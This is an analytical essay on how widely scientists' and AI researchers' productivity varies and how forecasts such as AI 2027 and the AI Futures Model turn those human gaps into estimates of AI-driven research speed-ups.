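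We can't tell directly whether intelligence varies as little as running speed or as much as paper counts, because test publishers fit IQ scores to a bell curve. But we can still ask whether modest differences in ability could produce such large differences in output, or whether something else does.

### Lotka's law

In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted the papers of 6,891 authors listed in *Chemical Abstracts* between 1907 and 1916 and proposed that the number of authors with n papers is about 1/n² of the number with one. So for every 100 authors with a single paper, there are about 25 with two, 11 with three, 4 with five and 1 with ten. *Crossing the hurdle* (Baccini, Barabesi and colleagues, 2013) quotes his observation that about 60 per cent of authors have only one paper, which follows from the formula.

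More recent counts are just as lopsided, though they cover different populations.

| Population | Group | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Polish scientists over three decades | Top 1% by output | about 10% |
| Polish scientists over three decades | Top 10% by output | about 50% |
| Computer science faculty in the US and Canada | Top 20% by output | about 50% |
| All publishing scientists, 1996–2011 | The 1% who published every year | 41.7% |

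The Polish figures come from *Top performers and top journals* (Kwiek and Roszka, 2026), which also reports that the top tenth produces about half of all papers across 11 European countries. The figures for computer scientists come from *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory* (Way, Morgan and colleagues, 2016). The last row comes from *Estimates of the Continuously Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce* (Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans, 2014), which also reports that the same 1 per cent wrote or co-wrote 87.1 per cent of papers with more than 1,000 citations.

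The last row exaggerates the gap between working researchers. Many of the 15 million presumably published once or twice as students and left science, and a paper that one core member wrote with nine other people presumably counts in full towards the core's share. The Polish and computer science figures better show how much colleagues differ.

### Shockley's eight hurdles

William Shockley, a Nobel laureate who had missed the cutoff on Terman's test as a boy, offered an explanation in 1957. He had collected the publication records of staff at American national laboratories and found that the logarithm of a researcher's paper count followed a bell curve, which means the counts themselves were lognormally distributed. His sample from the Brookhaven laboratory had only 88 people, but Fronczak, Fronczak and Hołyst found in *Publish or perish* that a lognormal curve also fits the output of more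 than 3 million authors in physics, engineering and computing.

Shockley suggested that a researcher has to do eight things to publish a paper: find a good problem, make progress on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write, write adequately, profit from criticism, persist in submitting the paper, and make the changes the journal wants. Failure at any one of them means no paper, so the effects of being better at each one multiply. Someone who is 50 per cent better than a colleague at all eight produces 1.5 to the eighth power, or about 26 times as many papers. If the effects added up instead, the advantage would be only 50 per cent. Someone who is twice as good at three of the steps and no better at the others produces eight times as many.

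Because output is the product of the steps, its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. A sum of many independent influences of similar size tends towards a bell curve, so output should be lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, even though each step varies only modestly from person to person.

If scientists' output follows a lognormal curve and the top tenth produces half the papers, a scientist one SD higher in log output produces about 3.6 times as many papers. Eight independent steps whose effects multiply would generate that spread if someone one SD above average at a single step were about 57 per cent better at it, which is a large difference but not an absurd one. The fit is imperfect. The same curve would give the top 1 per cent of Polish scientists about 15 per cent of the papers, but they produce about 10 per cent.

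Shockley's model also suggests why returns to intelligence could rise without a plateau. If each SD of general ability makes a researcher 9 per cent better at every step, output doubles with each SD, which is roughly the slope in the wider comparisons from SMPY. If each SD instead adds a tenth of the average researcher's level to every step, people 1, 2 and 3 SDs above average produce 2.1, 4.3 and 8.2 times the average researcher's output, so the absolute gain from each extra SD keeps growing.

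But the model can also put a ceiling on output. If each step is a chance of clearing a hurdle, its value can't exceed 1. A researcher who clears each of the eight hurdles four times out of five gets 17 per cent of attempts into print, so clearing every hurdle every time would raise output only about sixfold. Output can grow indefinitely only if there is no limit to how fast or how well a researcher can do some of the steps.

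Publication counts alone can't show which version is right. Zener (1968) closely matched the output of 161 researchers using only three factors, which he took to be curiosity, ability to learn and intellectual vigour. His curve has a maximum of 13 papers per person, about eight times the average, whereas a lognormal curve has no maximum. By contrast, *Methods for measuring the citations and productivity of scientists across time* (2009) counted papers per author in six journals and found more authors with very high counts than a lognormal curve predicts.

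The multiplying factors can also be things other than abilities. Fronczak and colleagues list research field, age, motivation, funds and number of co-workers alongside IQ as influences on output. If funds and co-workers multiply a researcher's output, they produce the same lopsided curve as talent does.

### Success that breeds success

In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described the Matthew effect, named after the verse in Matthew's Gospel in which those who have will be given more. He argued that eminent scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little. Other sociologists extended this idea to output. A researcher with an early success gets grants, students and a post at a better university, and these lead to more papers and then more grants. Through this process, called cumulative advantage, two people of equal ability can end up with very different output because one had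 a lucky start.

If advantages accumulate, the gaps between scientists of the same generation should widen as they age. Fronczak and colleagues found this widening in groups of scientists who had begun publishing in the same year. Six years into their careers, few had published far more than the rest, but after 18 years many had. Dropouts can't explain the change, because the groups included only people who published over a span of at least 18 years. If each person had a fixed rate of publishing, the relative gaps would have stayed similar or narrowed as luck evened out. However, the gaps would also widen if able researchers learned faster than others, so this evidence doesn't isolate the effect of resources.

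Grant competitions isolate the effect of past success better, because applicants just above and just below the funding line are nearly equal in merit. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes a study in which narrow winners went on to collect more than twice as much funding as narrow losers. The winners had more resources for new applications, and some of the losers stopped applying.

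Winning a grant does not always lead to better science, though. *Early-career setback and future career impact* compared young scientists who narrowly won grants from the US National Institutes of Health with those who narrowly missed out. More of the narrow losers dropped out, but those who stayed later wrote papers with more impact than the narrow winners did. Rejection may have driven out the less determined applicants, or taught the others something.

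Kwiek and Roszka note that cumulative advantage also can't explain differences among the youngest scientists, who have had no time to accumulate anything. Sociologists' rival explanation for these differences is the "sacred spark", the idea that some people are exceptional from the start.

Both explanations apply to departments. Way and colleagues found that computer scientists published about 2.7 more papers in their first ten years for every ten places higher their department stood in a prestige ranking. Better departments hire more promising people but also give them better students and colleagues, and the correlation alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

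### A stable personal factor and luck

Paper counts don't measure quality. *The Science of Career* points out that Peter Higgs, who won a Nobel prize for predicting the Higgs boson, had published only 25 papers by the age of 84, and that Gregor Mendel published seven in total. Citations are a common but flawed proxy for quality. Roberta Sinatra and colleagues used them in *Science* in 2016 to separate a scientist's personal contribution from luck.

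Under the random-impact rule, a scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) found the same pattern in other creative work. The rule suggests that a paper's chance of being a hit doesn't rise with experience, and that people produce most of their hits when they produce most of their papers.

Yet some scientists' papers do better throughout their careers. Sinatra and colleagues therefore modelled a paper's impact as Q times p, where Q is specific to the scientist and stays constant over a career, and p is luck, drawn for each paper from the same distribution for everyone in the field. They estimated Q by dividing the geometric mean of a scientist's citation counts by the geometric mean of p. For example, if a scientist has three papers cited 10, 20 and 40 times, the geometric mean is 20. If the geometric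 mean of p in the field is 10, Q is 2.

An invented example shows how luck can explain most of the difference between single papers while Q still matters over a career. If the logarithm of luck has an SD of 1 and the logarithm of Q has an SD of 0.5, Q accounts for only a fifth of the variation in impact between papers. But when each scientist's results are averaged over 30 papers, most of the luck cancels out and Q accounts for 88 per cent of the variation between scientists.

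Critics of Sinatra and colleagues object to reading Q as talent. Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, argues that talent isn't needed to explain the data. In his model, scientists cite a few papers at random and copy some of those papers' references, so papers that already have citations attract more. He shows that an upgraded version can reproduce the finding that led Sinatra's team to introduce Q. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021) argues more generally that citations could be very unequal even if scientific ability were not, for instance if everyone cited whichever paper already had the most citations.

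Q may not be fixed either. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) found periods in which a person's work does better than their usual, and its model treats these as temporary rises in Q. Even a constant Q would include the effects of anything else that stays constant, such as a famous doctoral supervisor or a post at a university whose papers journals take seriously.

### When a star dies

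The death of a prominent scientist gives some indication of how much other people's output depended on that person. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. Their collaborators' quality-adjusted publication rate fell by 5 to 8 per cent on average and did not recover.

The loss is small for any one collaborator, but if a star had 40 collaborators, their combined loss would equal the whole output of two or three of them. Comparing the star's own papers with a median researcher's does not include this effect. Output fell more among collaborators who worked on similar problems than among those who worked nearby, which suggests that they lost a source of ideas as well as a well-connected friend.

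A 2019 paper by Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin found that after a star's death, collaborators published less in the star's field, but scientists who had never worked with the star published more there. The newcomers' papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Some of these scientists had apparently been reluctant to enter the field while its leading figure was alive. So part of a star's large share of a field's papers comes at the expense of other people, and the field would have lost less than that share if the star had never existed.

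### Productivity apart from resources

The most prolific scientists may produce more because they have more money and time, or because of something about the scientists themselves. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, tried to separate these explanations with a survey of 4,003 American professors.

They asked the professors to imagine four changes to their jobs over the next five years: $250,000 more in guaranteed research funding, $1 million more, no administrative duties, and 20 more hours of administrative duties a month. The professors gave the lowest salary they would accept with each change. The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for a dollar of research funding, and $68 to avoid an hour of administration.

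Other things equal, a professor who expects to do a lot with extra funding will give up more salary for it, so the answers indicate something about productivity. Bertolotti and colleagues assumed that output equals funding times research time times a personal productivity factor, with funding and time each raised to a power that varies from person to person. They worked out the productivity factor from the answers and each professor's actual funding and hours.

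A professor at the 90th percentile of productivity was about 52 times as productive as one at the 10th percentile in the same broad field. The ratio was still about 29 after comparing people in narrower fields and adjusting for other differences. Among firms in the same industry, the ratio is usually between 1.5 and 5. If productivity is lognormally distributed, a ratio of 29 means that each additional SD of productivity multiplies output by about 3.7, close to the 3.6 implied by the Polish paper counts.

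Differences in productivity accounted for 46 per cent of the variance in researchers' output, or 80 per cent if one ignores how productivity varies with funding and time. Bertolotti and colleagues explain the gap by saying that more productive researchers obtain more resources. By their own formula, however, the fall from 80 to 46 per cent means that productivity and the resource terms moved in opposite directions on balance, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. How much of the variance comes from the researchers and how much from their resources is therefore less certain than the overall spread in output.

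The survey also measures professors' beliefs about themselves. Those who rated themselves highly did publish more and receive more citations, so the beliefs have some basis, but overconfidence would widen the estimated spread. Only 3.3 per cent of those invited completed the survey, although the respondents' publication and grant records looked much like everyone else's. Bertolotti and colleagues treat their figures as upper bounds. They also can't separate fixed capability from advantages built up over a career, so their productivity factor, like Q, may include reputation, a well-run laboratory and a good network.

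### How much belongs to ability

Intelligence is only part of a productivity factor that also includes drive, experience and accumulated advantage. The test-score studies described earlier found correlations of about 0.1 to 0.2 between admission scores and research output, or 1 to 4 per cent of the variance. Selection on drive can hide much of the true effect, so the true correlation could plausibly be 0.5, or 25 per cent of the variance. I think the share is somewhere between those estimates, and the data on papers and citations don't narrow it further.

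The table below shows what different correlations between ability and the logarithm of output would mean for a thousand researchers whose output is as unequal as that of Polish scientists. It assumes that output is lognormally distributed, so the most productive researcher publishes about 60 times as much as the median.

| Correlation | Share of variance | Output multiplier per SD of ability | Most able researcher's typical output, relative to the median | Most productive researcher's average ability, in SDs above the median |
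|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 1.3 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 1.5 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 1.9 | 7.8 | 1.6 |
| 1.0 | 100% | 3.6 | 60 | 3.2 |

The gap between the best and the median researcher is 60-fold in every row, so we can't tell from it alone which row is true. The gap would also be 60-fold if ability stopped mattering once someone became a researcher, and the differences in output came from drive, funding and luck. People who cite such a gap as evidence of enormous returns to intelligence are in effect assuming the bottom row.

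With a correlation of 0.3, someone who exceeded the most productive researcher by another 3.2 SDs in ability, and matched that researcher in everything else, would produce about 3.4 times as much. To produce another 60 times as much, they would also need a matching lead in drive, resources, luck and everything else that raised that researcher's output. These SDs are measured among researchers, who vary less in ability than the general population, so the multiplier for 15 IQ points would be somewhat larger than the multiplier for one SD here.

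These multipliers apply to the number of papers, and the amount of work a paper represents varies. In some fields a laboratory technician can be listed as an author on several hundred. Kwiek and Roszka found that the most productive tenth of Polish scientists differ from the rest almost entirely in how often they publish in the most prestigious journals, so they aren't ahead just because they split their results into more papers. But access to those journals depends partly on reputation, so cumulative advantage could still explain some of their lead. The gaps that AI researchers report between their best and median colleagues likewise reflect experience, resources and luck as well as ability.

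## What AI researchers say their best colleagues are worth

Researchers at the leading AI companies keep much of their work secret, so paper counts are a poor guide to their ability. Forecasters have instead asked people who worked with these researchers how far the best outperform the rest. Most of the numbers come from two small surveys, and some forecasters also look at pay.

### Eight friends

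In April 2025 a group of forecasters released AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. For *Takeoff Forecast*, one of its supporting documents, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) needed to estimate how much a company would gain if all its researchers were as good as its best. Between November 2024 and March 2025 they asked "some of our friends", current or former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

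The surveyors published only a paraphrase of their question, which asked respondents how much faster research at their company would go if all the staff matched its best person than if they all matched its median. The median of the eight replies was 6.25 times faster. Before reading the replies, the surveyors had guessed 4 times.

For research taste alone, the median answer was 3.25 times. The rest of the job is writing code and running experiments. If the advantages in the two parts multiply, the advantage in the second is about 1.9 times, so by these answers the best researchers stand out more for judgement than for engineering.

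The question is about the speed of a whole company with a fixed computing budget, so the answers aren't comparable with the roughly 60-fold gap in papers between the most productive scientist in a thousand and the median one. If the company employs a thousand researchers, 6.25 implies a factor of about 1.8 per SD of research skill, and 3.25 implies about 1.4. Paper counts gave 3.6, but one would expect a smaller factor for a company because faster researchers still have to wait for the same chips.

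Kokotajlo and Lifland also guess that the median researcher at a leading company has at least 3 times, and possibly 10 times, the research taste of the median AI researcher worldwide. Combined with the survey, that would give the company's best researcher 10 to 33 times the research taste of the worldwide median. Only the gap between the company's median and best researchers comes from survey answers.

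### Twelve more answers, and the shape of the curve

In December 2025 the same group, AI Futures Project, replaced its forecasts with a new model, *AI Futures Model* (2025). One input is the ratio of top to median researchers in taste, meaning the value of the experiments they select. According to a reader's summary below the LessWrong version of the post, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the model puts a researcher at the 99.9th percentile at 3.7 times the median. It also assumes that each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor, about 1.5.

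The reader doubted that this assumption holds far above the human range. One of the model's developers replied with results from a survey of 12 people, which covers only the human range. The developers had used the answers to compare the average value of an SD between the 90th percentile and the top with its average value between the median and the top. The median ratio was 1.01 if the top person is the best of 1,000 researchers, and 0.95 if the best of 100. On these answers, an SD is worth about as much near the top as lower down. The developer advised taking this "with a huge grain of salt".

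The table shows how precisely respondents would have to judge their colleagues to determine the shape of the curve. In every row, the median researcher is at 1 and the best of a thousand is at 3.7.

| Effect of each SD above the median | Taste at the 90th percentile | Best relative to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies taste by the same factor | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Adds the same amount of taste | 2.1 | 1.7 |
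| Adds nothing beyond the 90th percentile | 3.7 | 1.0 |

Saying that the best researcher is "about twice as good" as one at the 90th percentile is consistent with both of the top rows. The answers are evidence against the bottom row, since people who have worked at these companies evidently don't regard the top tenth of their colleagues as interchangeable. But people can't judge their colleagues precisely enough to distinguish 2.2 from 1.7, which is the difference between returns that rise ever faster and returns that rise in equal steps.

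Nobody has measured research taste on a scale, so the developers also had to convert each person's rank into SDs by assuming that taste follows a bell curve. The result therefore changes with the assumed number of researchers.

### How much weight the surveys can bear

With eight replies, the median is the average of the middle two, so 6.25 could come from a 5 and a 7.5, or from a 2.5 and a 10. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports answers to a related question. Five current or former employees of leading AI companies considered a company with 30 AI copies of each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Their estimates of how much faster AI would progress ranged from 2 to 20 times. If the eight friends disagreed as much, the true median among such people could be anywhere from about 3 to 14 through chance alone. With twelve answers,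 the range would still extend a factor of two above and below the estimate.

More answers would not correct a biased sample. Forethought warns that it found its five interviewees through professional networks, and that they best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress. The same warning surely applies to answers from friends of people who forecast an intelligence explosion. If the 12 came from the same circle as the eight, the agreement between the two surveys is also weaker evidence than it seems.

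Kokotajlo and Lifland's question asks "how much faster", and that wording may push answers up. When METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed people about the value of using AI in their work, respondents commonly thought about speed. METR expects gains in speed to overstate gains in value. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in a fraction of the usual time, though the project hardly needed one. Similarly, somebody who watches a colleague finish five tasks while others finish one may answer "five", whatever the extra tasks were worth. For research taste, the wording could push answers down, because a colleague who works at an ordinary pace on the right problem will not look fast.

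Forethought's interviewees disagreed about how much researchers could gain by choosing experiments better. One thought that many people already excel at this, and that noise in the data limits how good anyone can get. Another suggested that the value of experiments follows a power law, with a few far more valuable than the rest, so choosing better could help enormously. The first view suggests that returns to skill plateau, and the second that they rise steeply.

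The surveys are decent evidence that AI researchers see a several-fold gap between their best and median colleagues, rather than a gap of 20 per cent or a hundredfold. The answers are too imprecise to tell whether the gap is threefold or tenfold.

### Pay

Kokotajlo and Lifland also list differences in pay among their reasons for thinking that researchers vary widely in taste. They infer from pay that the median researcher is much further below the best than above the worst, and attribute this to companies hiring only people above a certain standard.

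Pay differs greatly among AI researchers. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), an essay from a group that studies trends in AI, gives rough figures of $50,000 a year for a postdoctoral researcher and over $30 million for a star at a leading company. Most of the star's colleagues earn less than a tenth as much, though often around a million dollars. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered packages of $100 million to hire top researchers away from OpenAI. The figures for stars are rough because they come from news reports and a package may cover several years.

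If pay were proportional to output, the stars would be well over ten times as productive as their colleagues, more than even the eight friends suggested. Epoch AI argues that productivity can't be inferred from pay this way, because of what the economist Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect. A small edge in ability earns a large premium when one person's work reaches a huge market and employers can't make up for lower quality by hiring more people.

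Suppose a company's AI products bring in $50 billion a year, and one researcher's ideas would make them 0.2 per cent more valuable than the next-best candidate's would. That difference is worth $100 million a year, and the researcher could capture much of it in a bidding war. A plumber who is 0.2 per cent better than the next one can charge perhaps 0.2 per cent more, because a plumber serves one customer at a time. American wages show the same pattern, according to Epoch AI. An actor at the 90th percentile of pay earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, whereas the ratio for truck drivers is 1.4.

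AI research meets the condition about reach, since nearly a billion people use ChatGPT and a handful of models serve them all. To show why hiring more researchers may not make up for lacking a star, Epoch AI imagines a company that can run only ten large experiments at a time. A star learns something useful from three of them, and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help, because they all learn the same two things. The star is only 1.5 times as good, but the company can't get the third insight without one.

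The example depends on the very good researchers all missing the same insight. If they missed different things, two or three of them together might match the star, and the premium would shrink. Epoch AI acknowledges that researchers differ somewhat and can coordinate, so how far more researchers can substitute for better ones remains an open question.

The essay gives several other reasons for high pay. Companies that believe they are in a race for a prize worth trillions of dollars a year will pay a lot for a slightly better chance of winning. Top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that rival companies haven't run, so a rival that hires one can save a lot of money on computing. Many of these researchers also manage teams, and employers may misjudge how much quality matters.

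The gap in ability could still be large, since a company would also pay $30 million for someone who really was thirty times as good. Because pay alone can't separate the two cases, salaries add little to the surveys, especially as the respondents probably knew roughly what their most sought-after colleagues earned. Epoch AI notes that simulating a star instead of an average researcher would speed up research much more if the pay gap reflects an equal gap in quality than if the superstar effect explains most of it. But it also doubts that people who expect an intelligence explosion rely heavily on pay as evidence.

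The superstar argument also has a less sceptical implication. If a crowd of very good researchers can't replace one star, more copies of a mediocre AI researcher can't replace a better one either. A modestly better AI researcher could then matter a great deal to a company that already runs as many copies as it can use.

### Experience, inside knowledge and control of the chips

Even if the surveys had measured the gap exactly, intelligence would not explain all of it. A company's best researcher has often worked on more large training runs than its median researcher, and may have seen the results of experiments that few colleagues know about. That experience and information can help someone avoid dead ends even if they are no more intelligent than their colleagues.

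Results also depend on computing power, which companies divide among teams, and a researcher with a strong reputation is likely to get a larger share. If the best researcher controls five times as many chips as the median one, and results grow with the square root of the chips, the chips alone would account for a 2.2-fold difference in results. An observed 6.25-fold difference would then leave a factor of about 2.8 to attribute to the researcher. The eight friends were supposed to imagine a whole company of such people sharing the same chips, where not everyone could have five times the median share. But they could judge their best colleagues only by what those colleagues had done with the resources they had, so their estimates may include the effect of extra chips.

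Authority also multiplies the effect of good judgement. The reader who questioned the AI Futures model objected that it averages taste across a company's staff, even though the top 0.3 per cent of researchers probably count for more than that average implies because they set the direction for everybody else. The developers agreed that a different method of combining people might be better but said they had run out of time to try one.

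*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) removes most of these differences in resources. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, mainly to compare AI systems against them. Each expert worked on one of eight research problems with the same budget of 40 hours on a single advanced chip. The same AI coding assistant wrote and ran everyone's experiments, so programming skill hardly mattered. The paper defines taste by the computing power it saves, so a researcher who reaches a given score with half the chip time has twice the taste. By that definition, the 3.25 in the earlier survey would mean reaching the same score with less than a third of the computing power.

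In the experiment, the experts' performance varied widely even under equal conditions. The strongest began by measuring how much results varied when they repeated a training run, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. This kept them from building on flukes. But a good supervisor can teach this habit, so even a controlled test of taste partly measures training. The experiment also had only about three experts per problem, too few to show how far the best researcher in a thousand stands above the median. And it didn't test the choice of which problem to work on, where the best researchers may have their largest lead.

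Some of these advantages would be easy to copy across instances of an AI system. A company could give every instance the results of all the company's past experiments, which no employee has time to read. The part of the advantage that depends on reasoning ability is probably much smaller than the whole. If the correlation between taste and general ability among AI researchers is 0.3 to 0.5, a factor of 1.5 per SD of taste becomes only about 1.1 to 1.2 per SD of ability.

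## How forecasts turn human differences into AI speed-ups

Forecasters use the gap between a company's best and median researchers to predict how fast AI systems would improve their successors. In their forecast for AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland express this speed as an AI progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than without it, given the same computing power. They assume a company has a superhuman coder by March 2027 and follow the company through three more milestones.

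| Milestone | Skill | Multiplier | Years to the next milestone with human researchers only | Time to the next milestone with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's | 5 | 4 | about 4 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The best human researcher's | 25 | 19 | about 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Above the best researcher by twice the gap between median and best | 250 | 95 | about 2 months |
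| Artificial superintelligence | Far above the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 | – | – |

At each of the first three milestones, the company can use 5 per cent of its computing power to run 30 AI workers for every human researcher, each working 30 times as fast as the best human. The first multiplier, 5, is based on a list of ways fast, cheap coding would help, such as catching bugs before an experiment runs, rather than on any comparison between human researchers.

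In *50*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Filan (2026) asked Lifland whether the scenario illustrated the forecasts or the two had shaped each other. Lifland said the takeoff forecast helped to space the milestones but mainly explained the team's reasoning. The numbers are therefore best read as judgements with the arithmetic written out.

### How the multiplier reaches 25

If a company replaced every employee with a digital copy that works 30 times as fast, research would speed up by less than 30 times, because the copies would share the same chips and each would have only a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of its own time. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that they would work at 0.6 times their current speed with a tenth of the computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 0.4 because AI companies' research needs more computing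 power, then extrapolated to 0.22 for a thirtieth. This gives a speed-up of about 7 (30 × 0.22). Extrapolating from the poll's 0.6 along a smooth curve would give about 14.

Running 30 times as many copies adds a factor of 3. This estimate comes from brainstorming what the extra copies could do, such as watching experiments and stopping the unpromising ones early.

The next step uses the survey of eight friends, whose answer of 6.25 compares a company of top researchers with one of median researchers. A real company already employs its best people, so Kokotajlo and Lifland count only half the gain on a logarithmic scale, which means taking the square root of 6.25 to get 2.5.

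These three factors multiply to about 52. But copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, and the forecasters "wildly guess" that this multiplies speed by between 0.28 and 0.95. A value near the middle of that range halves the total to 26, which they round to 25. Their 90 per cent range is 8 to 139.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also tried two other methods. The first listed every way in which such researchers could help and gave a speed-up of 417, which they thought was too high. The second started from Forethought's interviews about 30 fast copies of every employee, where the typical answer was about 5. They doubled this because the interviewers had asked about all AI progress, and only about half of that comes from software. They then multiplied by 2.5 for the quality of the best researcher, which gave 24.

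The estimates of 26 and 24 both include the same factor of 2.5 from the same eight people, which makes their agreement less impressive. Without that factor, both methods give about 10. Human differences therefore contribute a factor of 2.5 to the 25, and speed and numbers contribute the remaining factor of about 10.

### From 25 to 250

The next step depends entirely on differences between human researchers. On a logarithmic scale, a superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median. If the best human is three times as good as the median, this AI is nine times as good as the best human. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the survey's answer for research taste alone, 3.25, because they expect taste to be the main limit once AI systems do all the coding. The square of 3.25 is about 10, and 10 times 25 is 250.

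Squaring the survey answer also squares any error in it. If the best researcher's taste were worth only twice the median's, the multiplier would be 100. Using the survey's figure of 6.25 for all research skills would make it nearly 1,000. If the best researcher is three SDs above the median, this AI is nine SDs above it, so the forecast extrapolates from a survey about the first three SDs to the next six.

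Kokotajlo and Lifland define this AI's skill by the value of its work, so it is ten times as valuable as the best human by definition. Whether returns to intelligence continue then depends on how much research it takes to build such a system. They assume that by the time an AI matches the company's median researcher, the field will have done about ten years' worth of research at the 2025 pace, and that human researchers alone would need five more years to bring it level with the best. Total research would then grow 1.5-fold while the AI crossed the gap from median to best. They assume that each further 1.5-fold increase moves the AI up by another gap of the same size. Going from the best human to the ten-times system takes two more such increases, which raise the total from 15 years to 22.5 and then to about 34, or 19 more years of human research. AI researchers that sped up research 25-fold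 at the start of this step and 250-fold by the end would finish it in under four months.

The 19-year figure depends heavily on the first gap taking five years. If it took one year, the next two gaps would take 2.3 years in total, and if it took 25, they would take nearly 400. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80 per cent range is 2.3 to 380 years. They also asked professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch, three of whom estimated this step. Their combined median was one year instead of four months.

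The same assumptions determine whether the feedback loop speeds up. It does if crossing the gap raises the value of the AI's work by more than it raises the total research needed. In this forecast, research has to grow only 1.5-fold, so the loop would sustain itself even if the best researcher were worth 1.6 times as much as the median one. Almost any answer from the eight friends would have produced an explosion. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the returns to research effort at about 4, and the loop speeds up when they are above 1. Tom Davidson, who published an influential model of AI takeoff in 2023, had put them at 2 in 2022 and later at 1.2.

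The last step, to 2,000, is not based on any new evidence about people. The forecasters judged it equal to about 1.25 jumps of the previous size, which would multiply progress by 18. They cut this to 8 because they expected returns to be falling by then.

### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 replaced these separate estimates with equations that run continuously. It measures an AI system's capability by effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by software efficiency, so better software counts the same as more chips. In the model, research effort is taste multiplied by the rate at which the company completes experiments. This effort makes software more efficient, though each gain makes the next one harder.

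In the model, the best researcher has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste, which is a factor of about 1.53 per SD. At that rate, a researcher twice as far above the median as the best one would have about 14 times the median's taste, and one nine SDs above the median would have about 50 times.

An AI system moves up this scale in proportion to the logarithm of its effective compute. With the settings Lifland thought most likely in December, a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 1.3 SDs, which multiplies taste by 1.8. Each doubling of effective compute improves taste by 19 per cent, but each doubling of software efficiency makes further progress 24 per cent harder. Improvements in taste alone therefore can't keep the loop accelerating, and each doubling of research speed takes about 20 per cent longer than the last. In the AI 2027 forecast, each doubling took about 30 per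 cent less time than the last.

The two forecasts assume a similar gap between median and best researchers, 3.25 in one and 3.7 in the other. They differ mainly in how hard it is for an AI to cross that gap. Lifland's December settings imply that total research must grow about 5.3-fold to take an AI from the median researcher's level to the best researcher's, compared with 1.5-fold in AI 2027. For the new model, the group looked at how quickly past AI systems had moved through the human range on various tests.

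The human gap is now close to the size at which it would change the model's outcome. Lifland sets the best researcher's worth at 3.7 times the median. If that figure were above 5.3 and the other settings stayed the same, better taste would sustain the loop by itself. Eight or twelve answers from acquaintances aren't enough to distinguish those figures. The group allowed for this uncertainty by running the model many times with different settings, and taste alone sustained the loop in 38 per cent of the runs.

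A run can still reach superintelligence without this, because computing power keeps growing and coding keeps getting faster. In the median run, superintelligence arrives about five years after AI systems take over coding. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect it sooner than the model predicts, partly because the model omits the automation of chip design and production.

The model averages taste over a company's staff, so the company's taste is only about 1.09 times the median's. Raising everyone to the level of the best would multiply the company's taste by 3.4. That multiplier would be 1.9 if the group had kept its earlier assumption that having some of the best people captures half the gain. If the best researchers count for more than the average implies, 3.4 is too high.

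### Objections and a revision

A developer also replied to the reader who doubted that taste keeps growing exponentially far above the human range. The developer said the model includes an upper limit on taste, so growth is slower than exponential in practice. This makes the 50-fold figure less of a prediction, but it means that results far above the best humans depend on where the developers set the limit, which their survey of 12 people can't help them choose.

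Another reader objected to treating taste as a general capacity. In this reader's view, taste is a stock of rules of thumb that researchers learn from experiments, and it loses value as the field moves on to problems where those rules no longer apply. An AI system would then need a steady supply of new experimental results to keep its taste, let alone improve it. The model omits this constraint because it links taste directly to effective compute. If the reader is right, a limited supply of chips would slow improvements in taste as well as experiments.

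The AI Futures Project revised the model in August 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave separate estimates for the gap between median and best and for the "taste slope", which determines how quickly an AI system's taste improves. The last column below scales the 19 per cent from December by these changes, assuming that Lifland's slope was already 2.1 in December.

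| Estimate | Best researcher's taste relative to the median | Taste slope | Gain in taste per doubling of effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before August | 3.7 | 2.1 | 19% |
| Lifland, August | 4 | 2.3 | 22% |
| Halstead, August | 4.35 | 2.69 | 28% |
| Kokotajlo, unchanged | 4 | 3 | 30% |

If further progress gets 24 per cent harder with each doubling, as in Lifland's December settings, taste alone would sustain the loop on Halstead's and Kokotajlo's estimates but not on Lifland's. This comparison is rough because the three forecasters may also disagree about how quickly difficulty rises. It still shows that people who work on the same model and read the same evidence can disagree about whether the loop would sustain itself.

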